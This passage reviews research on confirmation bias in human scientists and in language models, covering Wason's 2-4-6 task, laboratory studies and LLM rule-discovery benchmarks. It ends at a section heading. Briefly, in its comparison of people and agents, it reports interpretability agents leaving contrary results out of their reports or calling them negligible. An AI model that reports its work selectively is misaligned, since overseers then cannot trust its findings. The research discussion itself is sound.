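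## Confirmation bias in human scientists

Most studies of interpretability agents describe confirmation bias using examples from single runs. Since 1960, psychologists have counted how often people show it, first in students solving a puzzle and later in scientists at work. Their counts can be compared with the agents' behavior, and they also show when a person has good reason to keep a hypothesis after a contrary result.

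### The 2-4-6 task

In the best-known experiment, described in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. Each student wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and Wason said whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule once they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, such as 1, 18, 23.

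Six students announced the correct rule on their first try. Another 22 first announced a wrong one, most often that the numbers increase in intervals of two, and one student never announced a rule.

Wason designed the puzzle so that confirming evidence alone would almost certainly mislead. The numbers 2, 4, 6 suggest a hypothesis H that lies inside the true rule R (the "too narrow" row of the earlier table). A student who believes in intervals of two and tries 8, 10, 12 or 20, 22, 24 will always hear that the triple fits. The student could try 6, 4, 2, but that triple fits neither H nor R, so the answer "no" also agrees with H. Only an increasing triple that breaks H, such as 1, 2, 3, can refute it.

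Triples that refute "intervals of two" are easy to find. Three different numbers can be arranged in six orders, only one of which is increasing, so a random triple has about a one-in-six chance of refuting it. Four random triples would refute it about half the time. The 22 students wrote 3.7 triples on average before announcing a wrong rule, but 15 of them never wrote one that conflicted with any reason they had given.

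### What the I:C ratio counts

For each student, Wason divided the number of triples incompatible with the student's ideas by the number compatible with them. This ratio, now called the I:C ratio, averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong.

The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that the six were trying to refute their hypotheses. Wason compared each stated reason with its own triple and with all later ones, so when a student moved on to a new idea, the new triples could count as incompatible with the old reasons. One successful student tried even numbers increasing in twos, then in fours, then even numbers in ascending order, and finally any ascending numbers. By Wason's method her ratio is above 2, although each of her nine triples fitted the reason she gave for it.

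A simpler version of the ratio counts each test once, against the hypothesis held at the time. If this student's reasons were her hypotheses, she would score zero. Figures from the two methods are therefore not comparable, and a high ratio in Wason's sense may come from changing one's mind often. (One of her triples was 6, 4, 2, with the reason "even numbers decreasing in two's". It was a useful test of whether order mattered, however one scores it.)

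The ratio also leaves out when students stopped. The six successful students wrote 8.0 triples on average before announcing a rule, more than twice as many as the others. Wason may have encouraged students to stop early by asking them to find the rule with as few triples as possible. Some students may also have treated an announcement as one more test, since Wason told them when they were wrong and let them continue. But they expressed considerable surprise at being wrong, which suggests they had been confident.

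Students did not always abandon a hypothesis after being told it was wrong. In 16 of the 31 cases that Wason counted, the next triple after a failed announcement still fitted the rejected rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, much like the agent that rephrased its description of a feature 45 times without running another experiment. However, of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule, 10 were right at their next announcement.

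The starting example also contributed to people's failure to find the rule. Carruth (2008), in *Assessing impact of instruction treatments on positive test selection in hypothesis testing*, describes a later study in which Van der Henst, Rossi and Schroyens gave people the impression that a random process had produced 2, 4, 6. Of these people, 55% found the rule, compared with 24% in the usual version. People normally assume that an experimenter chose the example to be informative, so they take its regularities seriously. An interpretability agent that begins with the 15 images that most strongly activate a neuron may similarly treat whatever those images have in common as informative.

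### Scientists and clergy

Mahoney and DeMonbreun (1977), in *Psychology of the scientist*, gave this puzzle to 30 scientists with doctorates and 15 conservative Protestant ministers, and found no significant difference in reasoning skill. The ministers took longer to propose a hypothesis and ran more experiments per hypothesis.

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977), a separate paper, reported that the ministers had used disconfirmatory logic almost twice as often as the scientists. The study included only 15 ministers, so a difference of that size could be due to chance. The study is better evidence that scientists share confirmation bias with other people than that they are more prone to it.

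Scientists also can't use most of what they know when they solve a puzzle about numbers. A biologist can often name the likely alternatives to a hypothesis about a gene and knows which controls would rule them out, but has no such knowledge of Wason's rule. Scientists who reason poorly on the puzzle might therefore still reason well at work.

Other studies give some reason for doubt, though. Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, in *When Falsification Fails*, describe a survey in which nearly half of 72 scientists failed to recognise that it is logically valid to reject a hypothesis when a result it implies doesn't occur. They also cite interviews with 40 NASA scientists, who were deeply committed to their own theories and thought this was a good thing.

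### Experiments in an artificial universe

In 1977, Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney studied confirmation bias with a task meant to look more like research. Participants proposed laws for a simple computer world in which particles moved among shapes. They then chose from pairs of new screens, in which one screen would probably confirm their law and the other allowed a test of an alternative. They tended to choose the confirming screen, but when a result plainly contradicted a wrong law, they used it to reject the law.

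The same people thus showed different degrees of bias in choosing tests and in reading results. Interventions meant to change which tests people choose may also fail. Carruth adapted the 1977 task and varied the instructions, for instance by telling some participants to disconfirm the hypothesis or giving them an alternative one. None of the instructions changed how often people chose positive tests.

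In 1978, Mynatt and colleagues built a larger universe with 27 objects on nine screens. Participants could fire a particle from any point in any direction and had to work out the laws of its motion. Invisible boundaries around two thirds of the objects deflected the particles. Half of the participants first received extensive instruction in the logic of falsification, but most participants still sought confirmation. The few who readily gave up hypotheses after contrary results ended up further from the laws than when they started.

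Garavan and colleagues later gave 20 science students an even more complex version, with 55 objects. Students told to generate several hypotheses and try to falsify them did significantly worse than students without this advice. With only 20 people in four conditions, the size of the harm is uncertain, but its direction is the same as in the 1978 study.

A likely reason is that an early hypothesis in a complicated setting is usually right in some details and wrong in others. Suppose a participant thinks that grey objects never deflect particles and large objects always do. One particle that passes a large object undisturbed refutes this hypothesis, but discarding all of it would also discard a correct claim about grey objects. Mynatt and colleagues suggested that people may need some theory, even an incorrect one, to find regularities at all. This led to the proposal that investigators should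 seek confirmation early, while they gather knowledge, and refutation later.

Running mostly positive tests is easier to justify in an agent's first two rounds, when it may still be learning what its hypothesis should be, than just before its final report.

In a simulated genetics experiment reviewed by Gorman (1994), Kevin Dunbar taught 20 participants that some genes switch others on, then gave them a system in which genes worked by inhibition. Every participant found evidence against activation, because enzyme output continued whichever genes were missing, but they differed in what they tried to do next. Six stretched the meaning of "activation" to fit the result, and seven kept looking for an activating gene until they gave up. The other seven tried to explain the surprising output, and five of them found the inhibitor.

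### When a contrary result might be an error

In these tasks the feedback was always correct, but laboratory results often aren't. In *How the possibility of error affects falsification*, Gorman (1986) asked groups of four people to work out number rules after warning them that 0 to 20% of the feedback might be wrong, although all of it was correct.

In an earlier study without the warning, groups told to propose disconfirming experiments had done better than other groups, but this advantage disappeared with the warning. About 60% of the time, groups protected their hypotheses by classifying contrary results as errors. About 40% of the time, they correctly concluded that there was no error, but they used so many experiments to check this that they did not test their hypotheses properly. The few groups that succeeded combined disconfirming tests with replication.

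Gorman (1989), in *Error, Falsification and Scientific Inference*, then returned to Wason's rule and compared the effects of possible and real errors. When 20% of the answers were wrong, participants repeated triples more often but still solved the rule significantly less often. Gorman's 1994 review gives success rates of 13% with real errors and 79% when errors were only possible.

Replication helps less here than one might expect. Suppose someone needs eight correct answers to identify the rule, and each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all eight are right is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If the person tests each triple three times and takes the majority answer, each majority answer is right about 90% of the time, but all eight are right only about 42% of the time. This takes 24 experiments, three times as many as Wason's successful students used.

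Gorman's participants also used a check that took less work, proposing a triple similar but not identical to the last one, such as 4, 6, 8 after 2, 4, 6. Getting the same answer makes an error in the earlier answer less likely and extends the pattern slightly. But the resulting log looks just like that of someone who only wants confirmation. A run of similar positive tests is therefore weaker evidence of bias when readings are unreliable, as with MAIA's image generator, than when they are exact.

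### How laboratories treat surprises

Dunbar also observed scientists directly. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed recordings of 12 weekly meetings that he attended in three leading molecular biology laboratories at one American university. The scientists discussed 165 experiments with 417 results, and more than half of the results (223) contradicted their predictions.

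The scientists usually went on to the next planned experiment when a result agreed with their expectations. When a result surprised them, they looked for an explanation and at first nearly always blamed the method, for example an incubation at the wrong temperature. They changed their explanations when the same surprise occurred again.

| Explanation offered | First appearance of the surprise | After replication |
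|---|---|---|
| A fault in the method | 196 (88%) | 33 (39%) |
| A theoretical explanation | 27 (12%) | 51 (61%) |
| Total | 223 | 84 |

Blaming the method was often a reasonable first guess. The scientists followed up 154 of the 223 surprises, and 70 of those (45%) did not recur. Some follow-ups used a modified method, so a failure to recur doesn't prove that the original result was an error. Still, a laboratory that rewrote its theory after every surprise would often have done so needlessly. In interviews, the researchers justified their caution by saying that experimental error is common.

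The scientists did not apply the same caution to the 194 results they had expected. A wrong incubation temperature can produce an expected result as well as an unexpected one. If they checked only the unexpected results, some errors that favoured their theories would have gone unnoticed. The recordings capture only what people said in meetings, so they can't show whether the explanations were correct.

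Fugelsang and colleagues tested a similar pattern in 32 participants with data about a red pill that might cause happiness. Every participant read several descriptions of the pill. Some gave a plausible mechanism, such as raising serotonin, some gave an implausible one, such as stopping the growth of a bacterium unrelated to mood, and some gave none. The data after each description showed either a strong link, with happiness 70 percentage points more common after the red pill than after a blue one, or a weak link, with a difference of 30 points.

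On a scale from 1 to 5, the strong data raised belief in the pill by 2.03 points more than the weak data when the mechanism was plausible, but only 1.27 when it was implausible. The researchers could still detect this influence of theory after 30 trials, but not after 40. People also needed fewer trials to accept weak results against a plausible theory than to accept strong results for an implausible one. A general reluctance to give up theories would not predict that difference.

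The laboratory scientists doubted a first counterexample but usually followed it up, which is roughly the approach that the earlier calculation about the dog neuron supports.

### Stopping when the answer looks right

Scientists can stop checking for errors prematurely. An experimenter who gets an unexpected value looks for a fault, corrects it and measures again. If the new value matches expectations, the experimenter stops looking, although other faults may remain.

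In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman told a well-known story about confirmation bias among physicists. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later physicists who got a value far above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, while those who got a value close to his looked less hard. As a result, published values rose gradually instead of jumping to the correct one. Feynman gave no figures, and a speech is weak evidence of what those physicists did.

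Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, provide more systematic evidence by comparing historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants with later, better values. Physicists had consistently reported uncertainties that were too small for their actual errors. This could have happened without any attachment to earlier values, because physicists can also overlook a source of systematic error. Henrion and Fischhoff compare this underestimation of uncertainty with the overconfidence that psychologists find in other judgements.

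A small calculation shows that selective checking could produce both the drift and the overconfidence. Suppose the accepted value of a constant is 0, the true value is 1, and measurements are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. Each physicist publishes a result if it is within 1 of the accepted value, and otherwise looks for a fault and measures again. The published results then average 0.28. If the next generation takes 0.28 as the accepted value and does the same, its results average 0.48, and the following generation's average 0.63.

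The values move slowly towards the true value, as in Feynman's story. The first generation's published results also have a standard deviation of only about 0.5, so the measurements look twice as precise as they are, even though no physicist in this example invents or misreads a number.

Physicists developed blind analysis to prevent this. The analyst works without seeing the final value, for instance because a colleague or a computer has added a secret number to it. The analyst looks for faults, decides which data to exclude and settles the whole procedure before seeing the true value. Frank Dunnington used an early version in the 1930s when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in his apparatus, so he had his machinist set the angle near a given value without telling him the exact figure. He measured the angle only after the rest of the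 work was complete.

Hiding the value removes one reason to stop, because the analyst no longer knows which result would match expectations. Like MAIA's separate image describer, it does not correct a poor choice of experiments. Blinding is also harder for an interpretability agent than it was for Dunnington, because the agent needs each result to choose the next test. It could not adapt its tests if the whole run were blind, but it could explore with the results visible and then fix a final set of tests before seeing their results.

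### Neurons that changed meaning with the dataset

Interpretability researchers also made mistakes before they gave this work to agents. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences in one dataset that most activated a neuron often seemed to share a single clear concept, but the top sentences from another dataset could suggest a different concept for the same neuron. The researchers attributed this illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

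Suppose a neuron responds to both sports results and cooking instructions. In a collection of news articles, the sentences that activate it most strongly may all be about sport, and a researcher who draws more examples from the same collection will keep finding sport. The procedure starts from inputs that activate the neuron, which Klayman and Ha's argument supports, but it draws them from too narrow a collection. This can happen even if the researcher has no attachment to the sports hypothesis, so the illusion is closer to an effect of narrow search than of confirmation bias.

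It can become confirmation bias at the next step, when a researcher who has seen twenty convincing sentences may see no need for a second collection, or may dismiss the recipes in it as noise. A test that could disprove the first interpretation exposed the illusion, and it was easy to run because anyone with the model could try another set of texts.

In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) asked for more such tests, arguing that the field relied too heavily on intuition and that this had sometimes produced only the appearance of progress. Single neurons were one of their two main examples. If a neuron fires only for cats, a researcher can test the intuition that the network needs it to recognise cats by disabling it and checking whether the network still recognises them. Morcos and others had reported in 2018 that a neuron's selectivity for one class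 was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it.

They demand claims that could turn out to be wrong, and this demand applies to the community as much as to the individual. A researcher who believes too firmly that a neuron detects cats does limited damage if the published claim is precise enough for someone else to refute.

### People and agents compared

The agents described so far do not look clearly worse than people at choosing tests. On average, only 4% of the triples from Wason's 22 unsuccessful students broke the true rule. By contrast, GPT-4 tried boats, helicopters and emotions on a transport function, and Claude Opus 5 tried "Copycat killer" on a supposed cat feature. But the agents had advantages. Their prompts often asked them to look for exceptions or try to falsify hypotheses, and an agent can send eight varied words in one request, whereas Wason's students wrote one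 triple at a time. The published transcripts are also a small selection. A fair comparison would need the same task, instructions and scoring for both.

The larger difference may be in how scientists and agents respond to an anomaly. The molecular biologists recognised that a result was unexpected, usually gave a reason and followed up 69% of the surprises. GPT-4 left the low score for "train" out of its report, and GLM-5.2 called a strong response to a healthy patient negligible. Neither model tested the point again. Two runs, compared with 223 recorded surprises, are too few to establish a rate, but missing follow-up is worth looking for in other logs.

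Agents also have less reason than human scientists to blame the method for a surprising result. A biologist who repeats an experiment may get a different result because a reagent has degraded. A neuron with fixed weights gives essentially the same activation for the same input, so a surprising activation usually reflects how the neuron behaves. The exceptions occur when a tool produces the input, as when an image generator adds a leash the agent didn't request, but the agent can inspect the image to check.

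People also correct one another. In *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*, Cowley and Byrne found that participants readily falsified a hypothesis when they believed it was somebody else's. So when a scientist can't see the flaws in a favourite idea, others in the field may still find them if they have a reason to attack it. Barez and colleagues describe three successive accounts of how small networks learn algebraic operations, which improved in this way over about two years.

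Working in a group is not enough to prevent confirmation bias. In Gorman's study, groups of four still dismissed contrary results as errors most of the time. Journal reviewers can be biased too. Mahoney sent 75 reviewers manuscripts with the same experimental procedure but different results, and the reviewers strongly favoured those that agreed with their own theoretical views. A critic seems to help if they did not propose the hypothesis and would gain something by refuting it.

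A lone interpretability agent has no such critic. It proposes the hypothesis, chooses the tests, decides which results to mention and declares the work finished. In most of the systems described so far, its report then goes directly to a scorer that never sees the log. Running ten copies adds agents that could criticize each other's work, but they have the same training, may make the same first guess, and have no stake in proving each other wrong.

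## Language models on Wason's number task

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted Wason's number puzzle for language models and counted how often the models chose tests that went against their own guesses. They also changed the instructions to see whether more such tests led to more correct answers. None of the studies of interpretability agents described so far tested this.

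### Eighty games with hidden rules

Each game begins with three whole numbers between −99 and 100 that fit a hidden rule. The model writes down a guess at the rule, tests a new triple, learns whether it fits and guesses again, for 45 rounds. It gets no feedback on its guesses. A second language model compares every guess with the hidden rule, and the game counts as a success if any guess was right.

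The hidden rules come in groups of four, and each opening triple fits all four rules in its group. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime numbers", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". The model therefore can't tell from the opening triple which rule applies. It plays one game for each pairing of a triple with a rule in its group, so four groups with five opening triples each give 80 games.

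Suppose the model guesses "all prime numbers". If the rule is "non-increasing", the positive test 5, 7, 11 refutes the guess. But if the rule is "all positive" or "contains a prime", every triple of primes fits, so only a negative test such as 4, 6, 7 can refute the guess.

### Turning each guess into code

To calculate the I:C ratio, Jhaveri and colleagues classified each test as compatible or incompatible with the model's latest guess. They used a coding model to turn the guess into a short Python function, then ran the function on the test triple. If the guess is that the gaps between the numbers are positive and growing, the function checks whether b − a > 0, c − b > 0 and b − a < c − b. It returns True (compatible) for 1, 2, 4 and False (incompatible) for 1, 3, 5. One of the researchers checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

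These figures use the simpler version of the ratio, so they aren't comparable with Wason's. They also leave out any other ideas the model had. When the researchers asked one model for its guess ten more times from the same point in a game, an average of 82% of the new guesses matched the original.

A failed game contributes all 45 of its tests to the ratio, while a successful one contributes only the tests before the first correct guess. The ratio therefore mostly describes failed games. For Qwen3-32B, for example, the 47 failed games supplied about 86% of the tests. A low ratio could be partly a result of failure, because a model stuck on a wrong guess has many more rounds in which to repeat the same kind of test.

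### Results with the ordinary instructions

Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models, three of them in two modes, and count these as eleven models. In thinking mode, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Without it, the models in this study gave only a one-line answer. Each cell below gives the success rate and the I:C ratio. The Dual-Goal and Think-in-Opposites columns show results with two changes to the instructions that come from research on people.

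| Model | Ordinary instructions | Dual-Goal | Think-in-Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without thinking mode* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% / 0.35 | 8% / 0.57 | 6% / 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% / 0.72 | 13% / 0.41 | 29% / 0.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% / 0.50 | 10% / 0.46 | 36% / 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% / 0.37 | 20% / 0.53 | 38% / 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 11% / 0.25 | 14% / 0.34 | 16% / 0.17 |
| *With thinking mode* | | | |
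| Qwen3-8B | 21% / 0.15 | 40% / 0.55 | 36% / 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% / 0.19 | 58% / 0.40 | 48% / 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% / 0.14 | 60% / 0.77 | 61% / 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35% / 0.32 | 50% / 0.61 | 46% / 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% / 0.36 | 58% / 0.81 | 59% / 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% / 0.66 | 78% / 0.77 | 78% / 0.75 |

With the ordinary instructions, success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and all the models ran more positive tests than negative ones. A ratio of 0.14 negative tests to each positive test means that about one test in eight used numbers that didn't fit the current guess.

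GPT-4o solved nine of the 80 games, each with its opening guess, before running any tests. In the other 71, it ran 45 tests and never found the rule.

Jhaveri and colleagues found a significant positive correlation between the I:C ratio and success, both among models in thinking mode and among models without it. When the two modes are combined, the rank correlation under the ordinary instructions is only about 0.1 over all eleven rows of the table, because thinking mode raised success and lowered the ratio. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 6% to 21% while its ratio fell from 0.35 to 0.15, and the two larger Qwen3 models showed the same pattern.

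A model can get much better at finding rules while running fewer negative tests, possibly because it considers several rules in its reasoning but can write down only one as its guess. If it writes "all prime numbers" but is also considering "non-increasing", testing 5, 7, 11 would distinguish the two rules, although the code counts that test as compatible with the written guess. Thinking models may also draw better conclusions from the same answers.

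The ratio does not reliably distinguish the games a model won from those it lost, either. With the ordinary instructions, four of the six thinking models had a higher ratio in games they won, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B had a higher ratio in games they lost.

### Two remedies from experiments on people

With Dual-Goal, the model has to describe two rules instead of one, a rule for triples that fit the hidden rule (called DAX) and a rule for all others (called MED). In a sample game that Jhaveri and colleagues published, the opening triple is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is "all even". With the ordinary instructions, the model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal, tests 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6, and keeps its guess when both fit. With Dual-Goal, it also guesses that MED triples are those whose second and third numbers differ. It tests 2, 4, 6, learns that it is DAX, and changes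 its guess to "all even".

Tweney and colleagues introduced the method in 1980 (Gale and Ball, 2005, *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task*). *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task* (Ball and Gale, 2006) gives a success rate of about 20% for the standard puzzle and over 60% for the version with two rules. One explanation is that people treat "no" as a failed attempt but "MED" as a useful example of something they are trying to describe.

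The choice of examples also affects how many people solve the puzzle. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025), about 75% of people solved it when experimenters also showed them 6, 4, 2 as an example of a MED triple, but only about 20% did when the example was 4, 4, 4. The triple 6, 4, 2 differs from 2, 4, 6 only in its order, which is what the rule is about. The language models got no MED example.

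In Think-in-Opposites, the model is instructed to pick one feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. In the game above, it might notice that the last two numbers are equal and test 12, −36, 8. That triple fits the rule, so the equality is probably irrelevant. The model is also explicitly instructed to test triples that contradict its current idea, so a higher I:C ratio partly reflects that it followed instructions.

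This remedy comes from Branchini, Burro and Bianchi's *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (2023). They used shapes to teach the strategy to 60 people, who learned, for example, to try shapes with curved sides if all those in an example had straight sides. Of the 60, 47 later found Wason's rule, compared with 22 of 60 people without the training. On their first announcement, 27 of the trained people were right, compared with 3 of the untrained people.

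The 2025 study added a group who listed the example's properties but did not look for opposites. Only 38% of them found the rule, so listing properties was not enough. The results for the other two groups match the 2023 results exactly, so the papers may share participants and shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

The training may have worked by giving people new hypotheses. In the 2023 study, 95% of the trained group tried a descending triple such as 6, 4, 2, compared with 60% of the others. Such a triple can't refute "numbers increasing by two", but it makes people notice that the order might matter.

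### How much the instructions helped

In thinking mode, Dual-Goal raised average success from 42% to 57%, and Think-in-Opposites raised it to 55%. Jhaveri and colleagues report in their abstract an improvement from 42% to 56%, but that figure matches only the six thinking models. Across all eleven rows, the average rose from about 32% to 39%.

Qwen3-32B shows the intended effect most clearly. With Think-in-Opposites, its success rate rose from 41% to 61% and its ratio from 0.14 to 0.54. In the games it won, the average number of tests it needed to find the rule fell from 10.8 to 6.4.

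QwQ-32B's improvement is harder to explain by reduced confirmation bias. Think-in-Opposites raised its success rate by nine points but left its ratio almost unchanged (0.37, up from 0.36). Dual-Goal more than doubled the ratio but raised success by about as much as Think-in-Opposites did. For this model, the number of negative tests made little difference to its success rate.

Without thinking mode, Think-in-Opposites raised success by about 6 percentage points on average and Dual-Goal lowered it by 6. Neither changed the I:C ratio significantly. Qwen3-32B did worst, falling from 33% to 10% with Dual-Goal, and its opening guess was right in all eight games it still won. These models had to answer in one or two short lines, which left no room to work out an opposite before choosing a triple.

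The benefit of Dual-Goal also depended heavily on the kind of rule. For the three rules about signs ("all positive", "all negative" and "mixed signs"), the thinking models' average success rose from 14% to 72%. For rules about properties such as being prime or a cube, it fell from 65% to 57%. These averages suggest that Dual-Goal's effect is largely concentrated in one category, the sign rules, although Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the effects of the two remedies are not concentrated in this way.

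A likely reason is that a model can't describe MED triples until it has found some. If the rule is "all positive", every triple of positive numbers fits, so the model finds no MED triple until it tries a zero or a negative number. Looking for one therefore leads it directly to the rule. With a rule like "all cube numbers", almost any triple is MED, so finding one reveals very little about the rule.

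In another version of the task, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of twelve possible rules for each opening triple and told them that all were equally likely. The model had four tests to find the right rule. In principle four tests are enough, since four yes-or-no answers can distinguish 16 possibilities.

In this version, Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. Qwen3-32B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 2.05 and its success rate by only two points, while Qwen3-8B's success rate rose by nine. The researchers think the task was too easy to show much difference. It may also be that Think-in-Opposites mainly helps models think of rival rules, as it seems to do for people, and so helps less when the rivals are already listed. The ratios with ordinary instructions were also much higher here than in the main experiment, which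 suggests that models run more negative tests when they know the alternatives.

### Training a model to test opposites

An agent's designers may not want to add special instructions to every task, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to build the habit into the model by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples). They had a model play 1,600 games with the Think-in-Opposites instructions and collected its 72,000 test turns, including those from failed games. They then trained a model to produce the same tests when given only the ordinary instructions. The final evaluation used none of the rules from training.

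| Model, all with ordinary instructions | Success | I:C ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own Think-in-Opposites tests | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Qwen3-32B's ordinary tests | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Qwen3-32B's Think-in-Opposites tests | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on its own Think-in-Opposites tests | 64% | 0.33 |

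The larger model clearly improved after training on its own tests. The smaller model gained 14 points after training on its own tests, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), but its ratio rose significantly.

Copying the larger model's ordinary tests doubled the smaller model's success rate without significantly changing its ratio. More than half of the improvement from 21% to 59% therefore didn't require examples of testing opposites. The smaller model could have learned other useful habits from the larger one, such as choosing more informative positive tests.

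### The Blicket machine

The researchers then gave the models a different puzzle, the Blicket task, to see whether the training had taught a general habit. Developmental psychologists use this task to study how children reason about causes. A machine turns on when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it, and the player has to work out which objects are blickets and how they combine. An OR rule requires at least one blicket, and an AND rule requires all of them. Jhaveri and colleagues added a third rule, requiring exactly one, and ran 192 games with four or eight objects.

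Adding Think-in-Opposites to the instructions helped on this task too, by an average of about 9 percentage points in thinking mode. Qwen3-32B improved most, from 57% to 86%. Without thinking mode, the average effect was close to zero.

Training on number triples transferred to the Blicket task only for the larger model, Qwen3-32B. Its score rose from 57% to 77%, a smaller gain than it made with the instructions. The three trained versions of Qwen3-8B scored between 34% and 38%, compared with 32% before training, and none of these differences was significant.

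The Blicket task also shows that models can favour one kind of rule before they test anything. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), GX-Chen and colleagues found in *Language agents mirror human causal reasoning biases* (2025) that agents reliably identified OR rules but failed on AND rules. Adults tend to have the same preference, while young children explore with less bias.

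This preference can make a reasonable series of tests misleading. Suppose three of eight objects are blickets, and the machine turns on only when all three are on it (an AND rule). An agent that expects an OR rule might test the objects one at a time, and the machine would stay off each time. It would also stay off for all 28 pairs. The agent could instead identify the blickets in nine tests by putting all eight objects on the machine, then removing each in turn and putting it back before removing the next. An agent that never tries this has searched too narrowly, even if it ignored no counterexamples.

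People often overcome this preference when they can experiment. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) let adults choose which combinations of objects to test and decide when to stop. The results suggest that adults did badly on AND rules in earlier studies because they could only watch the evidence, not collect it. Language models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests and still did worse than the best human explorers on AND rules.

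### Second attempts at mathematics problems

Finally, Jhaveri and colleagues tested the trained models on hard mathematics problems. When a model answered wrongly, they told it so and let it try again, up to five times. A model that sticks to its first approach might keep giving the same wrong answer.

| Problem set | Qwen3-8B, untrained / trained | Qwen3-32B, untrained / trained |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 33% / 60% | 73% / 80% |
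| Beyond AIME | 30% / 40% | 52% / 54% |

The gains were significant for the smaller model (p = 0.04 on both sets) but not for the larger one (p = 0.69 and 0.75). AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the smaller model gained ten correct answers and lost two.

This is the reverse of the Blicket result, where only the larger model improved significantly. The researchers suggest that the larger model had less room to improve at mathematics. But if training had simply made the smaller model less attached to its hypotheses, we would expect some sign of that on the Blicket task too.

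Mathematical retries also test the habit differently, because someone tells the model that its answer is wrong and it doesn't look for a counterexample. Anything that made its answers more varied would improve its chances over six attempts. The researchers did not include a version of Qwen3-8B trained on ordinary tests in this experiment, which would have been a useful comparison.

### Why broad rules favour negative tests

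Thirteen of the 16 rules in the evaluation are broad, each covering about 12% to 88% of all possible triples. The opening triple always also fits the narrowest rule in its group, which can lead models to guess too narrow a rule. Bertolazzi and colleagues have models guess hidden categories, and they likewise use categories broader than the opening examples.

Under these conditions, even random negative tests work well. If the guess is "all prime numbers" and the rule is "contains a prime", a random triple that doesn't fit the guess has about a one-in-three chance of refuting it. In the earlier example of a component that responds to 2% of images, a random negative test had about a 1% chance of refuting the guess. An instruction to run more negative tests could therefore help with number rules but waste most of an interpretability agent's budget.

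Think-in-Opposites might work better than a general instruction to run negative tests, because it changes one feature and can keep the rest. For MAIA's underwater image, that would mean showing the same subject on land. Jhaveri and colleagues did not test it on neurons or any other part of a network, and the models they used all date from 2025 or earlier.

### Games that a model can end

The study also can't measure premature stopping, because a model has to keep testing for all 45 rounds, whether or not it is confident. It can change its guess every round without penalty, and a game counts as a success even if the model finds the rule in the sixth round and gives it up in the seventh. An interpretability agent, by contrast, has to choose one explanation and report it.

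*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, let each model decide when to stop testing. A model could test up to 30 triples before making a single guess, which ended the game. It saw no opening example. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 of the 50 rules, averaging 16 tests per game. OpenAI's o1-preview found 12 with only 8 tests per game, and Banatt and colleagues think it would have done better if it had collected more evidence.

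Some models stopped testing when a simple test could still have corrected their answer. Llama 3.1 405B found 8 rules and came close on another 9, where its answer left out a special case, for example. A typical near miss is answering x < y < z when the rule is x ≤ y ≤ z, an error that testing 2, 2, 4 would have revealed. The model used only 12 of its 30 tests on average. Banatt and colleagues suggest telling such models to run more tests but did not try this.

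More tests don't always provide more evidence, though. DeepSeek-v2.5 used 27 tests per game and found only 6 rules. About ten of those tests repeated triples it had already tried, which added no information because a rule always gives the same answer for the same triple.

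## Language models guessing categories broader than the examples

An interpretability agent usually looks for a concept, such as dogs or road transport, and finding a number rule is only loosely similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues' benchmark FALSIFYBENCH is more similar because its hidden rules are categories of things. A model might see the names of three vertebrates and have to discover that the rule is "animal". An agent has much the same problem when a neuron responds to all mammals but the first images the agent sees all show dogs.

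The categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The hidden rule in each game was one of five broad categories: animal, artifact, body part, food or plant. The three opening items came from a narrower category within the rule, such as "vertebrate" or the more specific "owl". Twelve models played 100 games each.

A game lasts up to 20 turns. On each turn, the model can either test three new items or guess the rule. With every test, it also writes down its current hypothesis and reasoning. A second language model then tells it whether all three items fit the rule, but not which of them failed. A wrong guess uses up a turn, but the game continues.

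### A game about sense organs

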